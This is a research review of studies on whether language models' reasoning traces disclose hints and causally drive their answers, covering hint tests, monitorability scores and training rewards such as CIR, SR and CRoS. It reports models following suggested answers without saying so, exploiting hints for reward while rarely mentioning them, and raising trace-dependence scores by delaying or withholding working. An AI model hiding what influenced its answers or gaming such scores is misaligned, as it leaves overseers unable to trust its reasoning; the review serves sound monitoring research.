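
- Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
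- Choose one of the other options at random and ask again, with a remark that a Stanford professor thinks that option is the answer.
- Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
- Have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether the trace mentions the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of these switched answers whose traces mention the hint. In less conversational hints, the answer may appear in a block of metadata, or black squares may mark the correct options in worked examples and the suggested option in the question.

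The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), that study used six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left the hint out were longer, on average, than those that mentioned it.

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the developer and training method predicted it better than the number of parameters did. Disclosure also varied with the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's disclosure rate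 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints were used.

The measured rate also depends on the classification method. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods and got rates up to 12.9 points apart. On hints that appeal to someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.06). A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the visible replies that followed them. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and then suppress it in the reply. A simpler possibility is that the reply is short and leaves out much of the trace.

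In one comparison, the model that more often disclosed a hint's influence relied less on its trace when answering. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* tested two models on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer, with four language models as judges. Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. The researchers then prevented each model from attending to its trace while it answered, and measured how much its answer probabilities changed. The change was smaller for Qwen3-8B.

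The paper treats this as a flaw in the measure because a gradient-based measure ranked the models in the expected order. But a model that mentions its hints more often does not necessarily depend more on its trace, so a ranking by disclosure cannot show which measure of causal use is correct.

### Hints that work through the trace without being named

Zaman and Srivastava argue that an unmentioned hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful. A trace is a short text about a computation spread across a network, so it has to leave things out. In their view, a trace that omits the professor may be incomplete without being false.

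They tested this on three small instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The hint test classed at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. Replacing those traces with an ellipsis changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The models had therefore used some of these supposedly unfaithful traces, although in most settings most answers stayed the same.

A further experiment separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Each question has an original prompt and a hinted prompt, and the model writes a trace for each. The researchers then combine prompts with traces that the model wrote for the other version, and record the probability of the hinted answer:

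direct effect = P(hinted prompt, original trace) − P(original prompt, original trace)

indirect effect = P(original prompt, hinted trace) − P(original prompt, original trace)

If the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original prompt and trace, 0.30 with only the prompt changed and 0.40 with only the trace changed, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.30. The analysis uses only hinted traces that do not mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. A trace that never mentioned the professor could therefore still make a model more likely to choose the professor's answer after the hint was removed from the prompt.

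The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when metadata gave the answer outright, but smaller when the hint used black squares. For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the traces it wrote with the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

A positive indirect effect doesn't show that the arguments in the trace mattered. A trace written with a hint may end by naming option C, and the model may just copy that letter. *Thought Branches* (2025) lists several ways an unmentioned hint could act. It could produce plainly illogical reasoning or a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, and it could affect only the beginning or only the end of the trace. Resampling the trace from different points can distinguish between these possibilities.

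Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each hinted question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. They call this faithful@k and compute it with the Pass@K formula. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with the professor hint, it was close to 0.9 at k = 16. They argue that the rise with k shows that individual traces are incomplete, since the hint is more likely to appear when more traces are sampled.

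This is their weakest evidence. The score counts a mention of the hint in any of the k traces, so it goes up with k. If each trace had a 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 90%, yet a person who read one trace would learn of the hint only about one time in seven. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra samples barely raised the small models' scores.

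Their judge was also poor. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. They repeated the ellipsis test on traces with no hint-related words, and the findings held, but they did not repeat the faithful@k calculation on those traces.

The mediation result shows that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the trace, so the hint test should not be used to measure causal use. It still directly tests disclosure, and Zaman and Srivastava themselves call it a useful measure of reporting. If a trace argues for C on other grounds, a reader cannot learn from it whether the professor swayed the model, even if that argument produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues also found that traces were longer when models left out the hint, which counts against the idea that models omit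 hints mainly for lack of room.

### What outcome reward does to disclosure

The trace term implies that outcome-only training makes traces mention a hint more often only if traces that mention it reach the reference answer more often than those that don't. Suppose a hint is right 75% of the time and the model is right 40% of the time without it. Training then favours following the hint, but a trace that follows it gets the same reward whether or not it mentions the hint.

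*Faithfulness as Information Flow* built a training task from arithmetic questions that come with a professor's guess, which is correct with probability 0.75. It reports that standard reinforcement learning can raise the reward while traces under-report use of the guess. Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found that outcome-based reinforcement learning improved disclosure only modestly before the gains levelled off. Where training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

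Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked disclosure in more detail during ordinary outcome-only training. Monitorability means how well an outside monitor can tell from the trace what influenced the answer. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which both already wrote long traces. Each run used 800 steps of GRPO and rewarded correctness, plus 0.1 for format. Some runs used only one kind of question (mathematics, code, science, or instruction following, where a program checks whether the response obeys the instructions). Others combined all four kinds, or all but instruction following.

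Their score, which OpenAI researchers had introduced earlier, rewards a monitor for flagging real influence and penalizes false alarms. Let p₀ be the share of responses that give the hinted answer without the hint, and p₁ the share with it. The hint accounts for a fraction (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ of the hinted answers, and the rest would have occurred anyway. The monitor's hit rate is the share of hinted answers that it flags, divided by this fraction and capped at 1. The score multiplies the hit rate by the geometric mean of the rates at which the monitor correctly leaves unflagged the responses to the original question and the responses that resisted the hint.

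For example, if p₀ is 10% and p₁ is 50%, the hint accounts for 80% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 60% of all hinted answers has a hit rate of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If it doesn't flag 95% of the original responses and 90% of those that did not follow the hint, the average of those two rates is 0.925, and the score is 0.75 × 0.925, or 0.69.

The table gives the change in this score, averaged over both models and over tests in science, code, medicine and general knowledge.

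| Training questions | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All but instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

On most tests, the score rose quickly and then stalled or slipped, which matches the levelling off that Chen, Benton and colleagues saw. The table exaggerates the contrast between early and later gains, because the early figure compares the best of several checkpoints with a single starting score. Random variation alone would make that early gain positive and make later gains look smaller. Some runs did not improve at all. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its score slightly on science questions and substantially on code.

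Instruction-following data helped most in combination with other data. The highest scores that each recipe reached were:

| Training questions | Qwen3-4B | Distilled 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| All but instruction following | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| Instruction following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| All four kinds | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| All but instruction following, then instruction following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

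For the distilled model, training on instruction following alone did worse than training on the mixture without it, and also hurt performance on other tasks. The two-stage recipe did best for both models, but it ran for 1,200 steps instead of 800, so some of its lead may come from longer training. Xiong and colleagues suspect that strict requirements teach a model to align its reasoning with its output. Skill at following instructions did not explain the gains, because among models that had not trained on such data, it was only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to monitorability.

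As accuracy rose, monitorability rose on some tests and fell on others, with no consistent pattern across the two models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its trace.

To explain the gains, Xiong and colleagues compared checkpoints of their models. Higher-scoring checkpoints tended to have lower entropy, meaning they spread less probability over alternative next tokens. On medical questions, the correlation between score and entropy was −0.82 for the distilled model. In the higher-scoring checkpoints, the trace and the answer also attended more to the prompt, while the answer often attended less to the trace. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from lower entropy and closer attention to the prompt rather than from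 stronger reliance on the trace.

Because the hint is in the prompt, a model that attends more to the prompt has more opportunity to mention the hint, whether or not the hint affected its answer. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could make the model seem easier to monitor than it is. But attention is weak evidence of what a model relies on. Each token's attention adds up to a fixed total, so more attention to the prompt leaves less for everything else, and the averages combine attention from every part of the network.

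Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher monitorability also tended to follow the altered conclusion more often. For the distilled model, this relationship held in mathematics but varied elsewhere. So in at least one of the two models, disclosure and reliance on the trace's last lines increased together.

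In truncation tests, answers to harder questions generally depended more on the trace, but models disclosed less about what drove them. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, monitorability was lower on GPQA than on easier science questions, and it fell as logic puzzles grew larger. They suggest that a model that cannot work out a hard answer may use the hint instead without saying so.

Training on hard problems also kept the score low. After 400 steps of training on mathematics, the distilled model averaged 0.39 when the problems were easy, 0.36 when they were mixed and 0.21 when they were hard. Xiong and colleagues think that right answers were too rare on the hard problems for training to narrow the model's output. Raising the length limit in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average from 0.36 to 0.29, although accuracy rose slightly.

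## Tasks that can be solved without the written reasoning

In truncation tests, models depended least on their traces when the questions were easy for them. A possible reason, based on the trace term, is that the reward does nothing to keep a trace useful when writing it does not make a right answer more likely. The model would then leave its trace unused on tasks it can solve without one. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested this idea by training the model again on the same tasks with no trace.

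### Training the same model to answer at once

Both versions started from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and used the same GRPO settings, but the direct version had no tokens for reasoning. It was prompted to give only the answer, and its response began inside the answer tags.

On tasks where the reasoning version ended with both CIR and SR below 0.15, its final accuracy averaged 0.053 lower than the direct version's, on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks where either score was high, the reasoning version's accuracy was 0.18 higher.

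A CIR near 0 doesn't rule out that the trace helped the model learn the task and became vestigial later, as may have happened in the loan experiments. But the control, a direct version that never wrote a trace, learned the low-CIR tasks at least as well on average, so written reasoning wasn't necessary for learning them either.

The lead of 0.18 is harder to interpret, because Yu and colleagues sorted the tasks by scores from the finished reasoning version. If one run happened to discover useful working, its accuracy and CIR would probably both rise, which would put the task in the high-scoring group. That group also combines tasks whose traces influence the answer with tasks whose traces are merely easy to follow. A separate average for tasks with high SR and low CIR would show whether readable but unused traces come with any gain in accuracy.

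The control removes the reasoning trace, but the direct version could still do some working in the answer itself. In tasks such as sorting words or rotating a grid of numbers, the answer is a sequence, and the model can use the first part of it while producing the rest.

Better reasoning might still help on a task where a model is equally accurate with and without written reasoning. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks with CIR and SR close to 0, including two number-placement puzzles and the matrix task, where outcome-only training levelled off at an accuracy of about 0.3. When the model first learned to imitate step-by-step traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, the same training reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets of traces. Better reasoning was evidently possible, but training on outcome reward alone had not produced it. However, the traces may also have taught the model about the tasks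 themselves, and no version that answered directly received comparable extra teaching.

### Harder instances and weaker models

Yu and colleagues did not compare the two versions on harder instances of the same puzzles. The reasoning version could do better there, because longer calculations eventually require written intermediate results. A direct model might apply two operations to a grid correctly but fail with ten. However, a reasoning model whose traces have shrunk to a restatement of the operations would probably fail too.

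Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, varied the difficulty of one kind of task. Each question describes ten variables that are each 0 or 1 and how they depend on one another, then asks for a probability, such as the chance that one variable is 1 given the value of another. The solver has to sum over the possible values of the variables that the question leaves open (marginalisation), which takes more steps when more variables bear on the question.

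They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with GRPO, giving 0.8 of the reward for a probability within about 0.01 of the reference and 0.2 for format. They also used SFT to train the same models to output the probability with no reasoning. At 7 and 32 billion parameters, the models without reasoning tended to do better on the simpler questions, and the reasoning models on the more complex ones. A test of only simple questions would have made the reasoning look unnecessary. This comparison is less clean than Yu and colleagues' because the two sets of models differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned.

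Before training, models of all three sizes tried to marginalise in writing. Afterwards the two larger models still did, but the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, often gave a probability without any calculation. GRPO's extra weight on short responses cannot explain this change, because Lu and colleagues normalised the loss over tokens. On all three kinds of question in the study, the smallest model was also less accurate than its counterpart that answered directly.

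They suggest that training moved the small model away from written working because its attempts at it had rarely succeeded. If working leads to the right probability 5% of the time and an immediate estimate does so 10% of the time, the trace term favours the estimate, even though the task plainly calls for calculation. This is probably only part of the explanation. Before training, even the smallest model did better when prompted to reason than when prompted to answer directly, so it may have improved faster at estimating than at calculating.

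Traces can therefore stop contributing to the answer because a task is too easy for the model or because the model's written reasoning is too unreliable to help. The direct-answer control would show little difference in either case. The plateau at 0.3 suggests that unreliable reasoning was the problem on many of the eight puzzle tasks.

Yu, Chen and colleagues, who designed CRoS, also found that results vary with difficulty. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with outcome reward on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. Accuracy on the new puzzles rose from 44.0% to 55.6% at the easiest setting but stayed at 18.8% at the hardest. On the two kinds used in training, accuracy rose even at the hardest setting, from 2.0% to 29.5%. They suggest that shortcuts or memorisation may suffice on easier versions of familiar puzzles. Testing this would require a direct-answer version,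 which their comparison lacks.

### Difficulty and causal use

Researchers had linked the value of written reasoning to problem difficulty before RLVR became common. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that traces raise accuracy substantially only on mathematical, logical and algorithmic problems, mainly by helping the model carry out the calculation. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) measured difficulty by sampling ten answers to each question without a trace. Traces helped most on the questions that models usually got wrong without one. Most mathematics questions were of this kind, while most commonsense questions were easy.

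These studies measured whether models need written reasoning to solve a task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu tested whether the trace causally affects the answer by planting a mistake in it. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, and placed the mistake a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The table gives the share of altered traces that ended in a wrong answer, next to the model's ordinary accuracy on each set.

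| Questions | Gemma 2, 9B: accuracy / mistake reached answer | Llama 3.1, 8B: accuracy / mistake reached answer | Model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7B: accuracy / mistake reached answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% / 3.9% | 55.3% / 12.4% | 38.5% / 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% / 22.3% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 52.4% / 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% / 40.9% | 40.1% / 65.5% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, mistakes in the reasoning reached the final answer more often on question sets where the model was less accurate. Accuracy doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the kind of question also matters. Llama scored 55.3% on GSM8K, slightly below Gemma's 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, but its mistakes reached the answer 12.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for Gemma's.

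Jia and Mu consider the variation within MMLU their cleanest evidence, because all its questions have four options and they applied the same kinds of alteration throughout. For Gemma, mistakes reached the answer 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. But some of the alterations confidently assert a wrong option or rule out the right one. A model that is unsure of a fact may accept such a statement, and written working adds little to recalling facts. A high rate on recall questions may therefore reflect how easily the model is misled more than its need to reason.

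Jia and Mu found that difficulty matters far more than the type of change, but the type also made a large difference on multistep arithmetic. There, changing numbers in the reasoning affected Gemma's answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for changing the wording. On GSM8K, both rates were below 7%. The size of the numerical error barely mattered, since adding 1 to a number had about the same effect as doubling it.

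Scoring errors inflate the rates on BIG-Bench Hard. Two people independently labelled 500 continuations, and in a random sample of these the rate for BIG-Bench Hard was 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The rate was 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the benchmarks stay in the same order, but the gaps between them are smaller.

Jia and Mu attribute the distilled model's low rates to reinforcement learning, which they think taught it to check itself. But the model learned its habits by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so its results are weak evidence about the direct effect of outcome reward. Jia and Mu also altered only the steps the model writes after its thinking block. If that block stayed in its context, the model could have recovered the original value from it.

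*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that is part of the computation from reasoning that rationalises an answer afterwards. It notes that task difficulty and changes to the reasoning steps can help detect when a model relies on its trace, but do not prove that it relies on nothing else.

### Why studies of causal use disagree

The studies that measured how much the answer causally depends on the written reasoning, before and after outcome-only training, differ in several ways. All the runs in the table used GRPO.

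| Study | Training questions | Starting model | Worked traces taught first | Intervention and score | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, puzzles | One puzzle task per model, 40 tasks | Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | No | Cut the trace and force an answer; CIR | Fell on 19 of 40 tasks |
| Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, mathematics | Hardest level of MATH | Instruction-tuned | No | Same | Rose from 0.23 to 0.51 |
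| Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, eight low-scoring puzzles | One puzzle task per model | Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | Yes, 64 or 512 traces | Same | Rose to about 0.4; without the traces, fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Fu and colleagues, base | Varied mathematics problems | Qwen2.5-3B, base | No | Replace the trace with random reasoning; share of accuracy lost | Rose from 41.2% to 64.9% |
| Fu and colleagues, instruction-tuned | Varied mathematics problems | Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | No | Same | Fell from 61.2% to 58.7% |

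The table leaves out Wen and colleagues, who measured soundness, and Xiong and colleagues, who mainly measured disclosure.

The starting model probably explains part of the disagreement. Fu and colleagues trained a base model and an instruction-tuned model with the same questions, algorithm and test. Causal use rose only in the base model, which began with a weak link between trace and answer. Even on MATH-500, where causal use fell for the instruction-tuned model, it rose from 79.4% to 87.7% for the base model. Yu and colleagues trained only instruction-tuned models, so the instruction-tuned run is the better comparison, and its results largely agree with theirs. Each of Fu and colleagues' results comes from a single run.

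CIR also depends on the traces a model can already write. On the eight puzzles, CIR rose when the model was first taught worked traces and fell when it wasn't, with the same tasks, reward and score. The teaching also raised accuracy, so the experiment can't separate better traces from greater reliance on them.

Puzzles and mathematics may give different results because they differ in how much they need written reasoning. Accuracy rose by 45 points on the hardest MATH problems, but only from 0.59 to 0.62 on average in Fu and colleagues' instruction-tuned run, where the effect of the reasoning hardly changed. But puzzles and mathematics also differ in other ways. A proper test would train on one task at several levels of difficulty, with a direct-answer version at each level, and measure how much the reasoning causally affects the answer before and after training, which none of these studies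 did.

The effect of the choice of intervention is also untested, because neither group applied both tests to the same checkpoints. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.95 before it writes anything, but follows a wrong argument if one is placed in its trace. Its CIR would be close to 0, while random reasoning could remove most of its accuracy. The trace would then be classed as unused on the first test and decisive on the second.

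Training on a single puzzle may also make shortcuts easier to find than training on varied mathematics, because all 20,000 examples share one structure. None of these studies tested this by training on a mixture of the puzzles.

Training length could also matter. In Fu and colleagues' instruction-tuned run, the average effect of random reasoning dipped in the first 200 steps and recovered by step 1,000. On the logic set ProofWriter, it dropped from 49.9% to 15.2%, then recovered to 39.2%. A study that stopped early would have reported a much larger decline. One pass through the puzzle data takes about 156 steps at the batch size Yu and colleagues used, though the number of rollouts per step may differ between the two studies.

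Developers now usually start with models that already write long traces, and the largest gap in the evidence concerns these models. He and colleagues' comparison with random rewards suggests that outcome reward had little effect either way on hard mathematics. Fu and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with the same model after further GRPO, and found that GRPO helped it resist irrelevant facts. They did not replace either model's traces with random reasoning, which would have shown whether GRPO had made the model's answers depend more on what it wrote.

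## Training changes meant to make the answer depend on the trace

A model trained with outcome reward often doesn't use its trace to reach the answer. A model can also earn a consistency reward, such as ACRE's shuffle bonus, without using its trace. Other methods are meant to make the answer depend on the trace by changing the starting model, the reward or the weight update.

### Worked traces before reinforcement learning

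CIR may be low because the model rarely writes out the steps a task needs, which leaves reinforcement learning with little that is useful to reinforce. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested this idea on the eight puzzle tasks where CIR and SR had ended near 0. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to demonstrate each solution as a teacher would, with steps from which a verifier could deduce the answer. They then fine-tuned the model on these traces but not on the final answers, so that it would learn how to work through the tasks rather than learn the solutions. After that, they trained it as usual, using GRPO with an outcome reward.

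| Expert traces used in SFT | CIR after GRPO | SR after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Two examples were enough to raise both scores, and the scores kept rising during GRPO even though the reward was the same as before. This is consistent with how the trace term works, since it can strengthen a useful kind of trace only if the model already writes it sometimes. Final accuracy was also higher with the larger sets of traces.

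Some of the rise in CIR could come from the layout of the expert traces, which state their result at the end, because CIR counts a stated result as part of the trace. Layout cannot be the whole explanation, since SR rose even more and its scoring deletes the answer first. The traces still contained mistakes. In the matrix-task example that Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues print, the model crops a row to "5 8" and then writes "5 5" in the final matrix.

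It is less clear that the expert traces had to be correct. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) deliberately damaged the traces used for SFT. They used OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, and the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. A program inserted one of six kinds of error, such as a wrong operator or a forgotten step, and carried the wrong value through the rest of the trace. They varied the kind of error, its position, the share of damaged examples, and whether the trace, the answer or both were wrong. This produced 360 damaged training sets, plus one correct set.

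With SFT alone, accuracy (the share of problems where at least one of two sampled answers is right) fell from 43.6% with the correct training set to an average of 13.8% when every example was damaged. After GRPO, it rose to about 60% at every level of damage, and the worst of the 360 sets ended 1.8 points below the correct one. Accuracy after SFT had almost no correlation with accuracy after GRPO.

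An even more minimal starting set worked better. Misra and colleagues wrote traces that each work through a single sum, some of them incorrectly, such as one that gives 655 + 115 as 26. SFT on eight wrong sums, followed by GRPO, reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after SFT on thousands of correct GSM8K solutions and 35.0% with no SFT. Using eight correct sums instead gave 60.9%. The eight-point gap between two such similar sets suggests that chance played a large part, but nearly all the other sets of sums also did better than all 361 GSM8K sets.

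Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the form of a response and that reinforcement learning finds the reasoning. Their scoring supports the first claim, because it accepts an answer only after a particular marker, and the model without SFT formatted its responses badly. That model still got at least one of 32 attempts right on 80.1% of the problems, so it could often solve them.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Grade-school arithmetic is common in the text that models learn from, so a model may need only a little training to write out its steps. Puzzles such as futoshiki, or the Go problems called tsumego, are much rarer, so the expert traces may have supplied a method the model lacked. Some of Misra and colleagues' damaged sets also paired a wrong trace with the right answer, like the contradictory rollout in the train example, and so trained the model to ignore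 its own working. They measured only accuracy, which recovered after GRPO, and nobody checked whether the answers then depended on the traces. No one has run the matching control on the puzzles either, fine-tuning on damaged expert traces and then measuring CIR.

### Paying for causal importance or sufficiency

Expert traces may be unavailable, and they tie the model to the teacher's habits. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues therefore also tried adding one of their own scores to the outcome reward M:

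R = M + β · CIR  or  R = M + α · SR

GPT-4o-mini scored SR during training. Bonus weights of 1 worked best. Each bonus raised its own score and generally the other score too, and final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training. Three more runs with a CIR weight of 0.8 confirmed the final accuracy result, although the outcome-only model was ahead early in training. Calling the verifier cost too much to repeat the SR runs. On tasks where the model started near zero accuracy, neither bonus reliably helped, because neither provides information about how to solve the task.

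The gains in SR remained under the stricter score, SR−, so the model did not earn them by repeating the question.

Both formulas also reward wrong answers. With a weight of 1, a wrong answer after a clear trace gets as much SR-based reward as a right answer after a vague one. In the train example, the sound rollout and the contradictory one both have an SR of 1, so both get a reward of 2, while the slip gets 1. The SR bonus therefore does not discourage a trace that contradicts its answer.

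The printed traces show that a trace can score well without sound reasoning. One task asks for the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. The CIR-trained model wrote that it would fill in two lists, gave 39 apparently arbitrary numbers, and answered 557, which is in neither list. The SR-trained model quoted a string with five 1s and six 0s, found that two target patterns needed ten swaps each, and concluded that the answer was −1 because the two counts were equal, although such a string can be made to alternate. On a small number-placement puzzle, the SR-trained model still gave only a general statement of the rules. Other traces did improve. On the matrix task, both trained models wrote out the intermediate grids that outcome-only training had dropped.

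### A wider test on a 4-billion-parameter model

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues reported accuracy on the tasks they trained on, while Yu, Chen and colleagues compared several causal scores as rewards and tested on new kinds of puzzles. They trained a Gemma 3 model on puzzles about family and work relations and about number grids, then tested it on 100 problems of each of five unseen kinds. Only right answers could earn the bonus, so the model could not earn it with a clear but wrong trace.

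| Added to the outcome reward | Accuracy on unseen puzzles | Mean trace length in tokens | Traces that admit a hint changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.8% | 1,890 | 18.8% |
| Early answering | 34.2% | 350 | 4.8% |
| CIR | 34.2% | 316 | 10.7% |
| Added mistakes | 43.0% | 754 | 16.1% |
| SR | 43.8% | not given | 13.3% |
| CRoS | 46.8% | 1,762 | 34.0% |
| (Model before training) | 37.0% | 1,331 | 20.2% |

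The two rewards based on truncation made the model less accurate than it had been before training. On the puzzles used for training, the CIR model was only 2 points behind the outcome-only model, roughly in line with the earlier claim that accuracy holds. It fell further behind on new puzzles, but this depended on the training questions. When the researchers trained on the number grids alone, the CIR model scored 43.4% on the new puzzles, ahead of the outcome-only model's 39.2%.

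CRoS, the score based on shuffling the steps, came out best, but its lead varies a good deal.

| Test | Outcome only | CIR | CRoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems of each kind | 41.8% | 34.2% | 46.8% |
| 500 problems of each kind | 43.6% | 35.4% | 44.9% |
| Trained on number grids only | 39.2% | 43.4% | 45.0% |
| Trained on five kinds of game | 40.8% | 39.2% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters | 56.4% | not tested | 58.4% |

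The first row covers 500 problems in total, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3 points if the scores are independent. On the larger, more reliable test in the second row, CRoS leads outcome-only training by 1.3 points. CRoS led in every row, and its traces also passed a model judge slightly more often, with an average CoT-Pass@K of 43.4% against 41.4%.

Part of this success comes from how the method turns its score into a reward. Yu, Chen and colleagues rank the correct answers in each group by CRoS score and assign evenly spaced bonuses from −0.3 for the lowest to +0.3 for the highest. When they used the raw score with a weight of 1 instead, accuracy averaged 34.5% over five difficulty levels, compared with 38.0% for outcome-only training. Applying the same ranking method to CIR raised its average from 30.2% to about 34%, still below outcome-only training,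 so the choice of score also matters.

When the model gets a question right every time, outcome reward gives no signal, but the ranked bonus still does. It gives eight right answers eight different rewards, and after GRPO divides by their standard deviation, the top-ranked answer has an advantage of +1.53 and the bottom one −1.53. These advantages are the same however much the traces differ and whatever the weight of the bonus. Training can therefore keep improving traces after accuracy has levelled off, but it also amplifies tiny differences in a noisy score.

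The hints in the hint test suggested wrong answers, and the figures cover only cases where the model had been right without the hint and then followed it. Under a stricter count, which required the trace to name the source of the hint, the model scored 12.1% before training, 13.3% after outcome-only training and 26.0% after CRoS. Outcome-only training therefore showed a small rise on this count, whereas it had shown a small decline in the judge's scores.

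The CRoS model also followed hints more often. Its sycophancy score, averaged over the four kinds of hint, was 0.218, compared with 0.139 after outcome-only training and 0.106 before training. If that score is the share of questions on which the model adopts the hinted answer, the CRoS model followed hints without acknowledging them on about 14% of questions (66% of 0.218), compared with about 11% (81% of 0.139) after outcome-only training. This is a rough estimate because the averages may cover different questions.

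One response shows both effects. Asked for the chance of exactly two heads in six coin flips, the CRoS model correctly calculated 0.234375. It then wrote that the metadata in the prompt suggested 0.24609375, failed to find an error in its own calculation, and gave the suggested figure anyway. A model trained with the added-mistakes reward wrote out the same multiplication and put 0.24609375 after the equals sign. Both answers are wrong, but a reader could spot the influence in the first trace and would have to redo the arithmetic to suspect it in the second.

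The refusal rate also fell, from 68.7% with outcome-only training to 64.9% with CRoS on a benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, and from 7.6% to 4.0% on a set of unsolvable questions. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its trace may produce an answer while reasoning and then repeat it in the reply, even when it should decline. They think this may be an inherent drawback of rewarding causal use of the trace.

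### How a score can rise without better reasoning

Every score used as a reward measures a symptom of dependence, and a model can produce the symptom in other ways.

The easiest way to raise the truncation reward is to leave the working until late in the trace. The early-answering reward cuts the trace after 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its lines, and the bonus is the fraction of cuts that change the answer. Suppose that a ten-line trace reaches its answer in the fifth line and checks it in the rest. If the model cannot answer without the working, the first three cuts change the answer and the bonus is 0.6. A trace with nine lines of general remarks and all its working in the tenth gets 1.0. A trace of one dense line also gets 1.0 if the cut points round down, because every cut removes the whole line. The reward therefore penalises checking an answer but not brevity, which would explain why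 traces shrank from 1,890 tokens to 350.

Yu, Chen and colleagues propose a different route, in which the model leaves useful information out of the trace, so its answer is closer to a guess and changes wherever the trace is cut. Since only right answers earned the bonus, pure guessing would lose much of it on these open-ended puzzles, and holding back the working seems likely to lose less. Their measurements fit both accounts. A judge model rated 31% of the steps in the CIR model's traces as informative, compared with 52% for outcome-only training. Only 30% of the CIR model's traces explicitly derived the answer, against 74% for CRoS. Adding an SR bonus to CIR lengthened the traces again, from 316 to 1,376 tokens, and raised accuracy from 34.2% to 38.2%, which is still below outcome-only training.

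CIR had the opposite effect on the Qwen models of Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, whose traces gained intermediate steps. Outcome reward had reduced many of these traces to a vague sentence, and a model can hardly score on CIR when its trace contains nothing to remove. Gemma, however, already wrote long traces, and the easiest way to raise its score was to delay or drop what they contained.

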